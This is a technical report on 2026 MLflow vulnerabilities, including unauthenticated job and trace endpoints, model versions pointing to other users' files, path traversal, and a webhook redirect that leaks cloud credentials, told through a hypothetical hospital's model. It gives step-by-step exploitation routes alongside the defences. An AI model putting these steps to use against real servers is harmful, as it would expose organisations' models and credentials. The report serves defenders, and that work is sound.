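In the official CVE record, CERT Polska also rates the download flaw's impact on confidentiality "low" and scores the flaw 5.3 on the newer CVSS 4.0 scale. Neither record explains its rating. FIRST, the organization that maintains CVSS, reserves "low" for a limited loss that does no direct, serious harm. That might fit a server of practice models, but not one that holds a confidential model trained on patients' scans.

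The formula also limits how high any theft can score. A flaw that let a stranger with no account copy every model on a server would score 7.5, because copying leaves the originals intact. A team that urgently patches only flaws rated 9 or above would delay fixing it.

CVSS lets an organization adjust a score to its own situation. If the hospital rated the loss of confidentiality as high and marked confidentiality as especially important, the download flaw would score 8.3.

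On April 14, CISA recorded that a public demonstration existed and that attackers could automate the attack, so the low score does not mean it was difficult.

### Jobs and traces without a password

An attacker didn't need an account to exploit CVE-2026-2652. The flaw arose because MLflow's server combines two web frameworks, each with its own code for checking logins. The older parts use Flask, and many newer ones use FastAPI.

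NVD's *CVE-2026-2652 Detail* explains that the FastAPI check covered only addresses beginning with "/gateway/". For any other FastAPI address, the function that chooses a check returned nothing, so the server applied no restriction and didn't require a password.

This left two groups of addresses open in version 3.9.0 and earlier. One controls jobs, the background tasks that the server has been able to run since version 3.5.0. The other receives traces. Anyone who could connect to the server could submit or cancel jobs, read their results and add false traces to an experiment. CrowdSec points out that teams use traces to judge whether a model behaves correctly, so false ones could mislead them.

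The flaw affected servers that ran on uvicorn, which MLflow uses unless the operator chooses gunicorn or waitress. The web interface still prompted for a password, so the login seemed to work and an operator could easily miss the flaw.

### Two CVE numbers for the same open job addresses

CVE-2026-0545, published six weeks earlier, on April 3, covers the same job addresses but not the traces. According to GCVE (2026), a public database of vulnerabilities, it could let a stranger run code on the server under three conditions:

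- The operator has turned on job execution.
- The server's list of permitted job functions has at least one entry.
- A permitted function can do something dangerous, such as run shell commands or change files.

On the hospital's server, such an intruder could have used the server's cloud role to copy tumour-finder. Even if the permitted functions were harmless, the intruder could still have read job results or overloaded the server with jobs.

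ZeroPath's *MLflow CVE-2026-0545* traces this flaw to the same function as CVE-2026-2652. For the job addresses, the two numbers therefore describe one missing check, and the same repair should close both. The databases nevertheless disagree about the fixed version:

| Flaw | Source | Affected or fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-2652 | NVD | Fixed in 3.10.0 |
| CVE-2026-2652 | OSV's *GHSA-75cm-x2w3-8mgf* (2026) | Fixed in 3.10.0 in the description, but 3.11.0 in the version list |
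| CVE-2026-0545 | OSV's *PYSEC-2026-419* (2026) | 3.10.1 is the last affected version |
| CVE-2026-0545 | Snyk | No fixed version |

Version 3.10.0, released on February 20, very probably fixed both. Safe Security's *CVE-2026-2652* says the patch requires a login for all groups of FastAPI addresses, which would include those for jobs. The record for CVE-2026-0545 lists the "latest version" as vulnerable, but its number dates from January 1, so the text may have been written before the fix.

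Upgrading to 3.11.0 or later avoids the question, and is necessary anyway to fix CVE-2026-33866. If the hospital had upgraded only to 3.10.1, strangers could no longer have used the job addresses, but the billing analyst could still have downloaded tumour-finder.

CVE-2026-2652 has a severity score of 8.6 and CVE-2026-0545 has a score of 9.1, though Red Hat gives the latter 8.1 because it considers the attack harder to carry out. Red Hat suggests turning off job execution on servers that can't be upgraded yet, but this disables any feature that needs jobs.

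After MLflow 3.10.0, users needed an account to use the job endpoints, but an ordinary account apparently still gave too much access. Releasebot's notes show that version 3.17.0 limited job searches to the user's own jobs. Version 3.18.0 then allowed only administrators to use the general endpoint for submitting jobs.

### Attacks in summer 2026

CrowdSec, which sells a web firewall and lists of hostile network addresses, first recorded an attempt to exploit CVE-2026-2652 on July 20, 2026. MLflow's developers had released the fix five months earlier, but the CVE had been public only since mid-May. CrowdSec turned on its detection rule on June 24, so it would have missed any attacks before then.

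Over 17 days, CrowdSec counted 352 attempts from 129 network addresses, about 21 a day, with a peak of 67 on the last day. A little over a quarter of the addresses were in the Netherlands. CrowdSec suspects that the attackers rented cloud servers.

CrowdSec doesn't report how many of these attempts succeeded. A public test for the flaw only checks whether a server will return its list of jobs, so some attempts may have been searches for vulnerable servers. CrowdSec classifies 79% of the attempts as aimed at taking over infrastructure, 17% as preparation for ransomware and 5% as data theft. It doesn't explain how it inferred these aims, and a request for a list of jobs reveals little about what the sender plans to do.

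CrowdSec concludes that attackers want "the machine, not the models", but control of the hospital's server would give them both.

On October 27, EPSS estimated a 4.4% chance that attackers would exploit CVE-2026-0545 within 30 days. A team that checked only this number could have missed that CrowdSec had recorded attacks on the same job addresses under CVE-2026-2652.

Safe Security advises teams that ran an affected version to review the jobs and traces from that period. If the server's log includes user names, a successful job request without one is a warning sign.

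### Refusing requests that have no rule

The obvious remedy is for the server to refuse any request it has no rule for, which is called denying by default or failing closed. If a developer then forgets to add a check, the new feature doesn't work for ordinary users, and someone will probably complain. Under the old behaviour, the feature worked for everyone, so the team might learn of the mistake only from an attacker or a security researcher.

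This rule would have stopped the billing analyst's download. It would have stopped the job requests only if it covered FastAPI as well as Flask. It would have stopped the GraphQL search only if the server applied it to each field, because a rule for the single GraphQL address would have let every query through.

MLflow had adopted some form of this remedy by September 2026. Releasebot's notes for version 3.16.1 mention "fail-closed authorization" in a fix that makes the web interface available to people who aren't administrators. The new rule had apparently locked them out, which illustrates its main drawback. Developers must correctly list the addresses that have to stay open to everyone, such as the login page.

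The notes don't make clear whether the rule covers every part of the server. In November, MLflow 3.18.0 added a missing permission check for requests about individual workspaces. An administrator can test the rule by creating an account with no permissions and trying each feature the team uses.

Before a release, developers can also run an automated test that lists every address in the program and fails if any has neither a check nor an explicit exception. Researchers at Tachyon used similar reasoning to find CVE-2025-14297, another MLflow flaw, according to a post quoted in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-23821* (2026). They saw that MLflow used the list of checks widely and inferred that every address for experiments, runs or artifacts should have one. Finding a gap by scanning a server from outside is harder, because the scanner must try many combinations of users and permissions.

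Denying requests by default does not help when a check exists but examines the wrong thing. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-69148* describes one such flaw, in which MLflow checked a file's path but not whether the user was allowed to access the run it came from. Version 3.18.0 also fixed an upload request for which the server could check permission on one run but write the file to another. Developers have to find such mistakes by testing what each request can do.

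### What a reverse proxy would have stopped

A reverse proxy with its own login would have kept strangers from reaching the open job and trace endpoints, because it checks the login before either Flask or FastAPI receives the request. It would have protected the hospital even before anyone knew about the flaw, provided the firewall blocked direct connections to MLflow.

It would have done little against people who were allowed through:

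| Attacker | Open job and trace addresses | Model download and version search |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger with no login | The proxy stops them | The proxy stops them, and so does MLflow's login |
| Employee with a proxy login but no MLflow account | Not stopped | MLflow's login stops them |
| Employee with both | Not stopped | Not stopped |

Anyone who stole an employee's passwords would have that employee's access. The proxy could not have prevented the analyst's download, because to the proxy it would have been an ordinary file request from a valid user. To check whether that user may read experiment 42, the proxy would need a copy of MLflow's permissions, which someone would have to keep up to date.

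The hospital could also set the proxy to block certain addresses. If it doesn't use jobs, it can block the job addresses for everyone, including employees. Blocking the vulnerable download address would have protected tumour-finder, but it would also have stopped authorized colleagues from downloading models from the web pages.

If the proxy and MLflow both use basic password login, they read the password from the same field of the request, so a script can't send two different ones. The proxy can instead use a client certificate, a file on each user's machine that proves who they are. Somebody then has to install these certificates on every laptop and build machine, and revoke them when people leave.

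## Model versions that point to someone else's files

A model version in MLflow's registry stores a source, which is the address of the folder holding the model's files, rather than the files themselves. Whoever registers the version supplies that address. When someone downloads the version, the tracking server fetches the files from the address using its own permissions. A user can therefore enter the address of files they aren't allowed to read and get the server to read them on their behalf. Security engineers call a program that can be misused this way a confused deputy.

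MLflow's developers have been fixing variants of this flaw since 2023. They patched one as recently as October 2026, which had remained because an earlier fix was too narrow.

### The source field

When the hospital's imaging group registers tumour-finder, the MLflow client library sends the server the model's name, the source and usually the ID of the training run. MLflow's Java reference marks the name and source as mandatory. The source is a URI, an address that normally begins with a scheme such as "s3:" for a bucket or "file:" for a disk, and the server looks for the model's files there. The run ID records where the model came from. Databricks' *Create Model Version*, the reference for the same request in the hosted product, says the ID is there "for correlation".

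```
REGISTER   user -- name, source, run ID -->  server -- source -->  database

DOWNLOAD   user -- name, version, file -->   server -- source + file -->  disk or bucket

(with the server's own rights)
```

This design makes registering even a very large model quick, because nobody has to copy its files, and lets a team register a model that it trained outside MLflow. The server could check the address both at registration and at download, but MLflow does most of its checks at registration, so an address that gets past them stays in the database and works for every later download.

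### Reading the server's own disk

MLflow 2.1.1 and earlier did not check whether a model version's source folder had anything to do with a model. A user could register a version whose source was any folder on the server's disk, then download files from that folder. This flaw, CVE-2023-1177, exposed every file the server's account could read. On the hospital's server, that might include a file with cloud credentials, which would give the user access to the bucket that holds tumour-finder.

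MLflow 2.2.1 contained a fix, but GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package* also lists a flaw of this kind in versions before 2.3.1. In 2023 the developers added a setting, off by default, that allows "file:" addresses as sources for model versions. A GitHub reviewer asked for a warning that the setting could give access to arbitrary files.

The developers could not simply ban paths on the disk, because small installations keep their artifacts there. The server had to distinguish permitted addresses from forbidden ones, which is difficult because there are many ways to write the same address. GitLab lists at least eight path flaws in MLflow from 2024 alone. Four of them show how the checks failed:

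| Form of the address | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| A "file:" scheme or none at all | The server mistook a path on its own disk for a remote address |
| Special characters in encoded form | The server checked one form of the source but stored another |
| An extra part after "#" | The check skipped this part, but the server later used it as a path |
| An extra part after ";" | The same |

OSV (2026) rates the severity of the flaw with encoded characters at 7.5, based on an attacker who has no account and can read files but not change them.

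Several of these flaws involve path traversal. In a file path, two dots stand for the folder above, so a path can begin in a permitted folder and end outside it. JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024) describes an example in Weave, a Weights & Biases tool for tracking applications built on language models. Weave's server checked whether the permitted folder appeared among the path's parent folders without first resolving the dots. An ordinary user could therefore read a file of unencrypted API keys and use an administrator's key to gain administrator rights.

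To prevent this, a program has to convert the path to its final form, check it, and then open exactly the path it checked. The flaw with encoded characters shows that the last step is easy to get wrong.

### Writing to the server's disk

CVE-2025-11201 is a path traversal flaw in MLflow that let an attacker run code without logging in. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Tracking Server Model Creation Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) explains that the server used a path from the user in file operations without properly validating it. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025100624* (2025) adds that the attacker could upload files of their choice to the system.

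An attacker who can choose where a file goes may be able to put a program where the server will later run it. The program would then have the rights of the server's account, including access to every model in the bucket. The flaw's score is 8.1, only slightly higher than the scores of the flaws that merely exposed files.

Neither description specifies whether the path was the source or another path the server handles while creating a model. In either case, the operator could have limited the damage by denying the server's account permission to change program files.

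### An exception for prompts

MLflow also uses the model registry to store prompts, the text templates that teams send to language models. A prompt has no model files, which is presumably why the server skipped the source check for any version tagged as a prompt, even though users set this tag themselves.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-2614* (2026) describes how an attacker could add the prompt tag to a request, give any path on the server's disk as the source, and then download files through the ordinary route for models. The download code didn't check whether the version was a prompt, although a prompt should have no files to download. A check on either the request or the download would have stopped the attack.

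The flaw affected MLflow up to version 3.9.0. GitLab's description assumes an attacker without an account, which fits a server with no login. If the hospital had required a login, an ordinary account would probably have been enough to exploit the flaw, because anyone who creates a registered model can add versions to it. Red Hat rated the flaw "Important" for OpenShift AI and had no workaround that met its standards.

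According to SentinelOne, version 3.10.0 rejects a prompt whose source begins with "file:" or is an absolute path (one that starts at the top of the disk). This check did not cover relative paths, which start from the folder where the server is running and can use dots to leave it.

This gap explains CVE-2026-116690, which became public on October 27, 2026. *MLflow 3.10.0-3.16.1* (2026), an entry in the security company Pentest-Tools' catalogue, classifies it as an arbitrary file read. The entry has no description, but it links to a change in MLflow's code. Releasebot's notes for version 3.17.0 include the same change, which makes the server reject "schemeless path sources for prompt model versions". A schemeless source is an address without a prefix such as "s3:" or "file:". Because the server already rejected absolute paths, the change must mainly concern relative ones.

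CVE-2026-116690 is therefore almost certainly the same flaw as CVE-2026-2614, reached through a kind of path that the first fix missed. The affected versions also fit this explanation, because they begin with the release that contained that fix. A team that upgraded to 3.10.0 as soon as it came out would have remained exposed for another seven and a half months, until 3.17.0 came out on October 7.

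Pentest-Tools can detect the flaw with Nuclei, an open-source scanner, so attackers can probably automate the search for vulnerable servers too. According to the Pentest-Tools entry, CISA had not added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities under active attack.

Rejecting one more kind of path is a weak remedy because there have been so many kinds. For prompts, the server could ignore any source the user sends and refuse all file downloads, neither of which requires it to interpret a path.

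### Alice's private run and Bob's model

CVE-2026-69148 exposed a colleague's files even though the path check worked as its developers intended. Suppose Alice, in the imaging group, has retrained tumour-finder in an experiment that only her group may read. Bob, in billing, has an ordinary MLflow account and knows the ID of Alice's run. Run IDs are too long to guess, but they appear in links, scripts and logs, and Bob may also have noted this one when he still had access to the experiment.

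When Bob requests the weights from Alice's run directly, the server checks his permission on her experiment and refuses. He then creates a registered model, billing-test, which gives him MANAGE permission on it.

Next, Bob adds a version to billing-test. He gives the folder that holds Alice's artifacts as its source, and Alice's run as its run. The server uses his password to confirm that he is Bob, then checks whether he may add versions to billing-test. He passes this check because he owns billing-test, but the check doesn't cover the run he named.

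The server also looks up the artifact folder of Alice's run and checks whether Bob's source is inside it. The source passes because Bob has given both Alice's run and her folder. This check would catch a source elsewhere on the disk, such as a password file, but it only compares two locations, so the result doesn't depend on who makes the request.

Finally, Bob downloads the weights from version 1 of billing-test. The server confirms that he has READ permission on billing-test. It doesn't check his permission on Alice's experiment, because the download request refers only to his own model. It then reads the file from Alice's folder and sends it to him.

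The official CVE record, which Lutra Security reproduces, rates the harm to confidentiality as high, although CERT Polska had rated it low for CVE-2026-33866, a similar download flaw.

Since version 3.15.0, the server has checked whether the user has READ permission on the run or logged model before it compares the paths, according to the security company SecureLayer7 in *CVE-2026-69148*. Bob's attempt to register Alice's files now fails.

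### Why the server needs both checks

A path check needs only the source and the run to determine where a file is. A permission check also needs the user's identity, to determine whether that user may read the file.

The server must check both that the files belong to the run Bob names and that he may read that run. If it checked only his permissions, Bob could name one of his own runs and give Alice's folder as the source. He would pass, because he may read his own run, and the server would then open Alice's files.

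The two checks must also use the same run ID. MLflow accepts two spellings of the run ID field, one with an underscore and one with a capital letter. Releasebot's notes for 3.17.0 list a fix for part of the permission code that had apparently ignored the second spelling. Another fix in that release rejects requests that give conflicting values under the two spellings, because the server might otherwise check Bob's permission on one run and then use another. A further fix in 3.18.0 makes the server authorize the run and model IDs it actually uses.

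In the public demonstration of CVE-2026-69148, Alice's files are on the server's own disk. The hospital keeps its files in a bucket, and it is unclear how strictly older versions compared bucket addresses with the run. The release notes for 3.17.0 list a change to validate sources "against declared resources", which suggests that some sources had not been compared before. The same release restricts sources that name an unfamiliar storage server, because connecting to one at a user's request can lead to server-side request forgery.

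If the server checks permission on the source experiment only when a model version is registered, withdrawing that permission later does not stop downloads through the version. Suppose Alice gives Bob READ for a week so that he can test the model, and he registers it as billing-test. When she withdraws the permission, he can no longer open her run, but he can still download the files through billing-test. To prevent this, the server would have to check Bob's permission on Alice's run at every download.

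That would also interfere with legitimate sharing. A team might want everyone in the hospital to use an approved model without seeing the experiment behind it. MLflow would then need a way for Alice to approve the release, so that Bob couldn't publish her files just by registering them.

### Identifiers, copies and the user's own rights

The server could stop accepting addresses from users. To register a model, Alice would send only the ID of a run or logged model, and the server would look up the location in its own records. A user can't change such an ID to point to a neighbouring folder or to the server's password file. This would have prevented CVE-2023-1177 and both prompt flaws, since all three depended on a path from the user. It would probably have prevented CVE-2025-11201 too.

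Opaque IDs would not have stopped Bob, who could still have sent the ID of Alice's run. JFrog found a comparable flaw in ZenML Cloud, a hosted service for machine-learning pipelines. An attacker with permission only to view another customer's server could create a new role in their own organization and enter that server's ID. The service didn't check the attacker's rights over the server, so the new role made the attacker its administrator. A server that accepts IDs must therefore still check permissions, but the check is simpler because the server no longer has to interpret an address.

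Teams could no longer register a model directly from an outside location. They would first have to import it into MLflow, which takes time and storage space for a large model.

Another design is for the server to fetch files with the user's own permissions. When Bob downloaded from billing-test, the server would use a credential that can open only what Bob may read, and the storage provider would block access to Alice's weights. This would work even if MLflow's developers had forgotten a check. Signed links don't provide this protection, because the server signs them with its own credentials and could also sign one for Alice's files.

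A user's cloud permissions don't protect files on the server's own disk, so the server would also have to stop opening those files for users. The hospital would need to set storage permissions for each user too, and keep them consistent with MLflow's. Giving each workspace its own bucket and credential would take less work and still prevent Bob from accessing Alice's files.

When a user registers a model from the web interface, Databricks copies it to a location that its Workspace Model Registry manages, so later downloads don't depend on an address the user supplied. But the copying step needs the same permission check, or Bob would receive a copy of Alice's model. The copies also take up space, and deleting the original doesn't remove them.

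For open-source MLflow, opaque IDs with a permission check at every download would be the most practical way to end the series. Downloading files with the user's own rights protects better against mistakes in MLflow's code. That is worth the extra administration for a confidential model like tumour-finder, but probably not for a server full of practice models.

### What an operator can do now

Upgrading to 3.17.0 fixes CVE-2026-116690 and the older flaws, and 3.18.0 includes the later corrections to the permission checks. But an upgrade may not undo earlier misuse, because the fix for CVE-2026-69148 applies when a user registers a version. A version that Bob registered before the fix probably still gives him Alice's files.

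The hospital should therefore review the versions already in its registry. SentinelOne recommends looking for sources that refer to paths on the server's disk and removing suspicious ones. That would expose misuse of the prompt flaws, but if the hospital normally stores artifacts on that disk, Bob's version would look ordinary. To find it, an administrator has to check whether each registered model's owner can read the runs behind its versions. If the owner can't read one, the administrator should find out why, though the owner may have lost access since registering the model.

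Under proxied access, the bucket's own log would be little help, because it would record only that the server had read Alice's files, which also happens whenever she downloads them herself.

An operator can also restrict sources by setting `MLFLOW_CREATE_MODEL_VERSION_SOURCE_VALIDATION_REGEX` to a pattern. The server then rejects any new version whose source doesn't match, according to MLflow's environment variable reference. The variable is unset by default. NewReleases' *pypi mlflow 2.22.3* lists the same control as an addition to MLflow 2, under a slightly shorter name.

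A pattern that allows only addresses in the hospital's own bucket should block paths on the server's disk. It would not stop Bob from pointing a model version to Alice's files, because they are in that bucket too. A strict pattern might also prevent people from saving prompts, so the hospital should test both prompts and models before relying on it.

SentinelOne also advises running MLflow under an account that can't read sensitive system files. This limits what a path flaw can expose, but the account still needs access to the server's database and any credentials the server uses. Where possible, the hospital should have the cloud provider issue temporary credentials to the machine, so that no permanent key is stored on disk.

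## The MLflow webhook flaw exploited in August 2026

CVE-2026-64849, a flaw published on August 17, 2026, let strangers fetch the temporary credentials that some MLflow servers get from their cloud provider as needed. The flaw was in webhooks, the feature that notifies other services when a registered model changes.

### Webhooks and their test function

A webhook is a web address that a program contacts when a certain event happens. Suppose the hospital wants its build system to test every new version of tumour-finder. An administrator gives MLflow the build system's address and selects the event "new model version". When the imaging group adds a version, the server sends the build system a message with the model's name, the version number and the source.

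MLflow's *Webhooks* describes the feature as experimental and lists other events that can trigger a message, such as a new alias. It also describes a test function that immediately sends a sample message to the webhook's address and reports the result, which helps administrators catch mistyped addresses. In the vulnerable versions, the function also returned the text of the receiving server's response, which made it very useful to an attacker.

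MLflow's login is off by default, so anyone who can connect to the server can create and test webhooks. When the login is on, only administrators can.

### Server-side request forgery and the metadata service

In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server send requests on their behalf. The hospital's MLflow server can connect to machines that an attacker on the internet can't, such as internal databases and administration pages. If the attacker can choose where the server sends a request and read the response, the hospital's firewall offers little protection, because the request comes from inside the network.

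On a cloud machine, the most valuable target is often the metadata service, which gives programs on the machine details about it and temporary credentials for its role. On Amazon's cloud, the service has the fixed address 169.254.169.254, which works only from the machine itself. The older version answers any simple request to that address, including one that a stranger has caused MLflow to make.

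### CVE-2026-2393 and the first check

According to OpenCVE (2026), MLflow's server originally sent webhook messages to any address a user entered, without checking it. A user could enter the address of an internal service. OpenCVE gives this flaw, CVE-2026-2393, a severity score of 7.1.

The developers added a check on webhook URLs in version 3.10.0, released in February 2026. It accepts only HTTPS URLs and rejects hostnames that resolve to private or reserved IP addresses, including that of the metadata service. The server runs the check when someone creates a webhook and again before it sends a message.

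The record for CVE-2026-2393, published on May 11, lists only versions before 3.9.0 as vulnerable. MLflow added the check in 3.10.0, according to its later advisory, so a team that relied on the record and upgraded only to 3.9.0 probably had no protection.

The check can also block legitimate notifications, such as those to the hospital's build system if it has a private network address. An operator can allow private addresses with a setting, but this removes the protection for internal services, and MLflow's documentation warns against doing this in production.

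### How a redirect got past the check

The new check covered the address that the user entered, but not every address that the server then contacted. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-64849*, which reproduces MLflow's advisory, explains how an attacker could exploit this on a server without a login:

1. The attacker creates a webhook that leads to a web server they control. Its address is public and uses HTTPS, so MLflow accepts it.
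2. The attacker calls the test function. MLflow checks the same address again and sends the sample message.
3. The attacker's server replies with a redirect, a standard instruction to go to another address. This one leads to the metadata service.
4. MLflow follows the redirect without checking the new address, and the metadata service answers.
5. The test function returns that answer to the attacker.

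The HTTPS rule didn't help, because it also applied only to the first address. The person who reported the flaw confirmed it on MLflow 3.13.0 with default settings. They had no cloud machine to test on, so they put a fake secret on a local web service and read it through MLflow.

Some redirects preserve the request's type and contents. According to the advisory, an attacker could use these redirects to make MLflow send commands, such as a shutdown, to an internal service.

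The check had a second gap. MLflow looked up the webhook's hostname twice, once to check its IP address and again to connect. An attacker who controlled the hostname could change the address between the two lookups, a form of DNS rebinding that needs no browser. The advisory calls the redirect the reliable method, probably because with rebinding the connection must still use HTTPS, and an internal service would rarely have a valid certificate for the attacker's hostname.

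### The fix in version 3.15.0

Since version 3.15.0, MLflow has checked the IP address of each connection after opening it and before sending any data. Redirects go through the same check because they open new connections. Changing the IP address that a hostname points to no longer helps an attacker, because MLflow checks the address it has connected to.

The first version of this fix missed some IPv6 addresses. An address in IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, can contain an older IPv4 address, and MLflow didn't decode that inner address before deciding whether the destination was public. Researchers reported four ways around the fix, and the developers blocked them in version 3.16.0. Teams whose networks translate between the two systems need at least that version.

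| MLflow version | Which webhook addresses the server checks |
|---|---|
| 3.3.0 up to 3.10.0 | None |
| 3.10.0 up to 3.15.0 | The address the user entered |
| 3.15.0 up to 3.16.0 | Every address it connects to, except some IPv6 forms |
| 3.16.0 and later | Every address it connects to, including those forms |

(Each range excludes the second version.)

### Other features that contact an address for the user

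A check on webhooks doesn't protect other parts of MLflow that send requests. Docker's *CVE-2026-71211* describes a flaw in MLflow's gateway to commercial language models. A user could enter any address as the model provider's, and the gateway would send requests there and return the full response. MLflow had a function for checking webhook addresses, but the gateway never called it. Even with login enabled, any user with an ordinary account could exploit the flaw, whereas webhooks required an administrator.

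CVE-2026-115886, published on October 23, is a similar flaw in the feature that connects MLflow to TruLens, a tool for grading the output of AI applications. Pentest-Tools' catalogue entry, *MLflow &lt;3.17.0* (2026), classifies it as server-side request forgery that requires no login. The entry gives no further detail, so it is unclear whether an attacker could only send requests or also read the responses. The developers fixed the flaw in version 3.17.0.

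MLflow could reduce the risk of such omissions by sending all requests to user-supplied addresses through one shared function that checks every connection. Developers would still have to make sure that outside libraries, such as the one for TruLens, used that function.

### Publication and attacks

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 12 | A researcher, freeman-bb, privately reports the redirect flaw to MLflow's developers |
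| June 26 | Another researcher, AUTHENSOR, finds it independently and reports it publicly on GitHub |
| August 17 | The CVE record becomes public |
| August 19 | CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities under active attack |
| September 2 | CISA's deadline for US federal agencies |

The security company watchTowr said attacks began within hours of the CVE's assignment, according to Arghire's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* in SecurityWeek. AUTHENSOR had published its report more than seven weeks earlier, so attackers had longer to prepare than this suggests. Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026) also overlooks that report, giving August 2 as the date of disclosure.

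watchTowr's evidence came from honeypots, decoy servers that record what attackers try to do. Yordan Ganchev of watchTowr told Cyber Daily that attackers were targeting MLflow on cloud machines "in an attempt to extract credentials and secrets". This is good evidence of what the attackers wanted, but a decoy can't show how many real servers they robbed.

CISA's listing supports watchTowr's account that attacks took place. CISA also notes in the official CVE record, MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), that attackers can automate the attacks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) repeated the warning on the day of the listing.

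CISA told agencies to follow its forensic triage requirements as well as its instructions for fixing the flaw, according to the catalogue entry reproduced in stack.watch's *MLflow &lt;3.15.0 Unauth POST /api/webhooks/{id}/test exposes internal metadata svc* (2026). An agency that upgraded on the last permitted day would have been exposed for 16 days after publication, so it also needed to check for signs of an earlier break-in.

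None of these accounts names a victim, gives the number of compromised servers or reports a stolen model. SIRP's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) lists the use of the flaw in ransomware attacks as unknown. Some organizations may have lost credentials without noticing, and others may have noticed but not disclosed the loss.

### Corrections to the CVE record

The original record listed every version before 3.15.0 as vulnerable. By October 2, the description that SIRP reproduces started the range at 3.3.0. A scanner using the original range could have wrongly flagged a server older than 3.3.0 for this flaw, though such a server would have had many others.

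The word "unauthenticated" in the original description was also misleading. The flaw doesn't bypass MLflow's login, and the corrected description in Rapid7 (2026) explains that an attacker can exploit it without credentials only if the login is off.

The severity score of 9.3 is based on the attacker needing no account and the damage extending beyond MLflow to other systems, as it does when someone steals cloud credentials. CVE-2026-2393 scores 7.1 because it is rated as requiring an account and affecting only MLflow, although an attacker could aim it at the same internal services. The two flaws' other ratings are identical.

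### From the server's credentials to the weights

A stranger who obtains the temporary credentials of the hospital's MLflow server can use them from their own computer to connect directly to the bucket, which accepts the credentials as the server's. Under proxied access, the stranger can then download or replace tumour-finder without going through MLflow's permission checks.

On a proxied server without a login, however, the stranger could already download every model through MLflow itself. With the login on, only an administrator could exploit the flaw, and administrators can already read everything. The flaw therefore often let an attacker do little more to the models on the attacked server than they already could.

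The flaw added much more to an attacker's access if the credentials also worked elsewhere. Suppose a hospital researcher starts a second MLflow server for experiments, leaves the login off and gives it the same cloud role as the main server. The test server holds nothing valuable, but a stranger could use it to steal credentials that open the main server's bucket, and a DENY for tumour-finder on the main server would not stop them.

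The flaw could also expose models under direct access, where a visitor normally lacks a credential for the bucket. If the server's role could read the bucket, for example because the team had added signed links, an attacker could use the stolen credentials to read the models.

Temporary credentials usually expire within hours, but an attacker can obtain new ones while the flaw remains open. Robbie Mueller of the security company ArmorCode told Cyber Daily that, in the worst case, the attacker uses the credentials to explore the rest of the cloud account. How far they get depends on the permissions of the server's role.

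### How well the defences work

| Defence | Stealing credentials through a redirect | Reaching other internal services | Using credentials already stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade to 3.15.0 or later | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
| Metadata service that requires a session token | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Outgoing connections only to approved addresses | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
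| Server role limited to one bucket | No effect | No effect | Limits the thief to that bucket |

Upgrading is the most direct remedy, and the fixed version was available when the CVE record came out. Teams should upgrade to at least 3.17.0 because of the TruLens flaw. Those that can't upgrade yet and don't use webhooks can block the webhook addresses at a reverse proxy.

Upgrading MLflow doesn't cancel stolen credentials. On Amazon's cloud, an administrator can add a rule to the server's role that rejects all credentials issued before a certain time. The rule may interrupt the MLflow server until it receives new credentials. The administrator should also check the list of webhooks for unfamiliar addresses, but an empty list doesn't rule out an attack, because an attacker who could create a webhook could also delete it.

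The newer version of Amazon's metadata service blocks this attack by requiring a session token. A program must first get the token with a different type of request, then include it in a header when it asks for credentials. The webhook attacker controls where MLflow sends its request but can't make it take these two steps. Google Cloud and Azure require a special header, which should also stop a redirected webhook.

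Similar flaws in other AI tools support this. The Hacker News' *Chainlit AI Framework Flaws Enable Data Theft via File Read and SSRF* (2026) describes one in Chainlit, a framework for building chatbots, and another in Microsoft's MarkItDown tool. In both cases, the researchers' route to Amazon credentials depended on the older metadata service. The operator has to make the token mandatory, since a machine that accepts both versions is still vulnerable. Old programs that don't support tokens will then stop receiving credentials, so the hospital should first check what else runs on the machine.

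The token does not protect credentials stored elsewhere. Rapid7 describes CVE-2026-4035, a gateway flaw in MLflow before 3.11.0 that could send the server's environment variables to an attacker. If the hospital had put a bucket key in one of those variables, the attacker could have stolen it without contacting the metadata service. Someone who can run programs on the server can also use one to request a token.

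Limits on outgoing traffic stop the attack earlier. If the hospital's server may connect only to its database, its bucket and a few approved webhook addresses, it can't reach the attacker's web server and never receives the redirect. Before version 3.10.0, these limits wouldn't have protected the credentials, because an attacker could enter an internal address directly and Amazon's ordinary network rules don't filter a machine's requests to its own metadata service. Blocking that service on the machine would also cut off an MLflow server that gets its bucket credentials there.

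Someone has to maintain the list of approved addresses, which must include the team's language-model providers if it uses the gateway. The list should be as short as possible, because an approved website could have a page that redirects visitors to any address specified in a link.

Limiting the server's role to one bucket is worthwhile even on a fully updated server, because it reduces the harm from undiscovered flaws. A thief with the server's credentials then can't open the hospital's other buckets or start machines at its expense. Unless the bucket accepts connections only from the server's network, the thief can still copy tumour-finder, because the server needs access to its weights.

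## Model theft with stolen credentials, and what the logs show

A thief with a working username and password can copy a model without exploiting a software flaw. The server checks the password and permissions, then sends the file. X-Force Red, an IBM team that companies hire to test their security by attacking their systems, has stolen models this way during tests, and IBM published two studies on the subject in 2025. Whether a company notices such a theft depends on its logs, and the most useful ones are off by default.

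### From a phished employee to a registered model

Hawkins, in *Becoming the trainer*, describes seven attack scenarios from the team's work. The first two together make up a theft from MLflow:

1. The testers deceive an employee with a phishing message and get into the company's network.
2. They gain higher privileges in Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages a company's Windows accounts.
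3. They use these privileges to reach a data scientist's workstation, where they find credentials for Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's cloud service for training models.
4. They log in as the data scientist and open a notebook that sends its results to an MLflow server. The notebook contains the MLflow username and password in clear text.
5. They log in to MLflow, list the registered models and download one with all its files.

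Upgrading MLflow would not have prevented this, because the testers used an account that had permission to read the model. Under MLflow's default settings, any account on the server would have been enough for the last step, even one belonging to someone who had never worked on the model.

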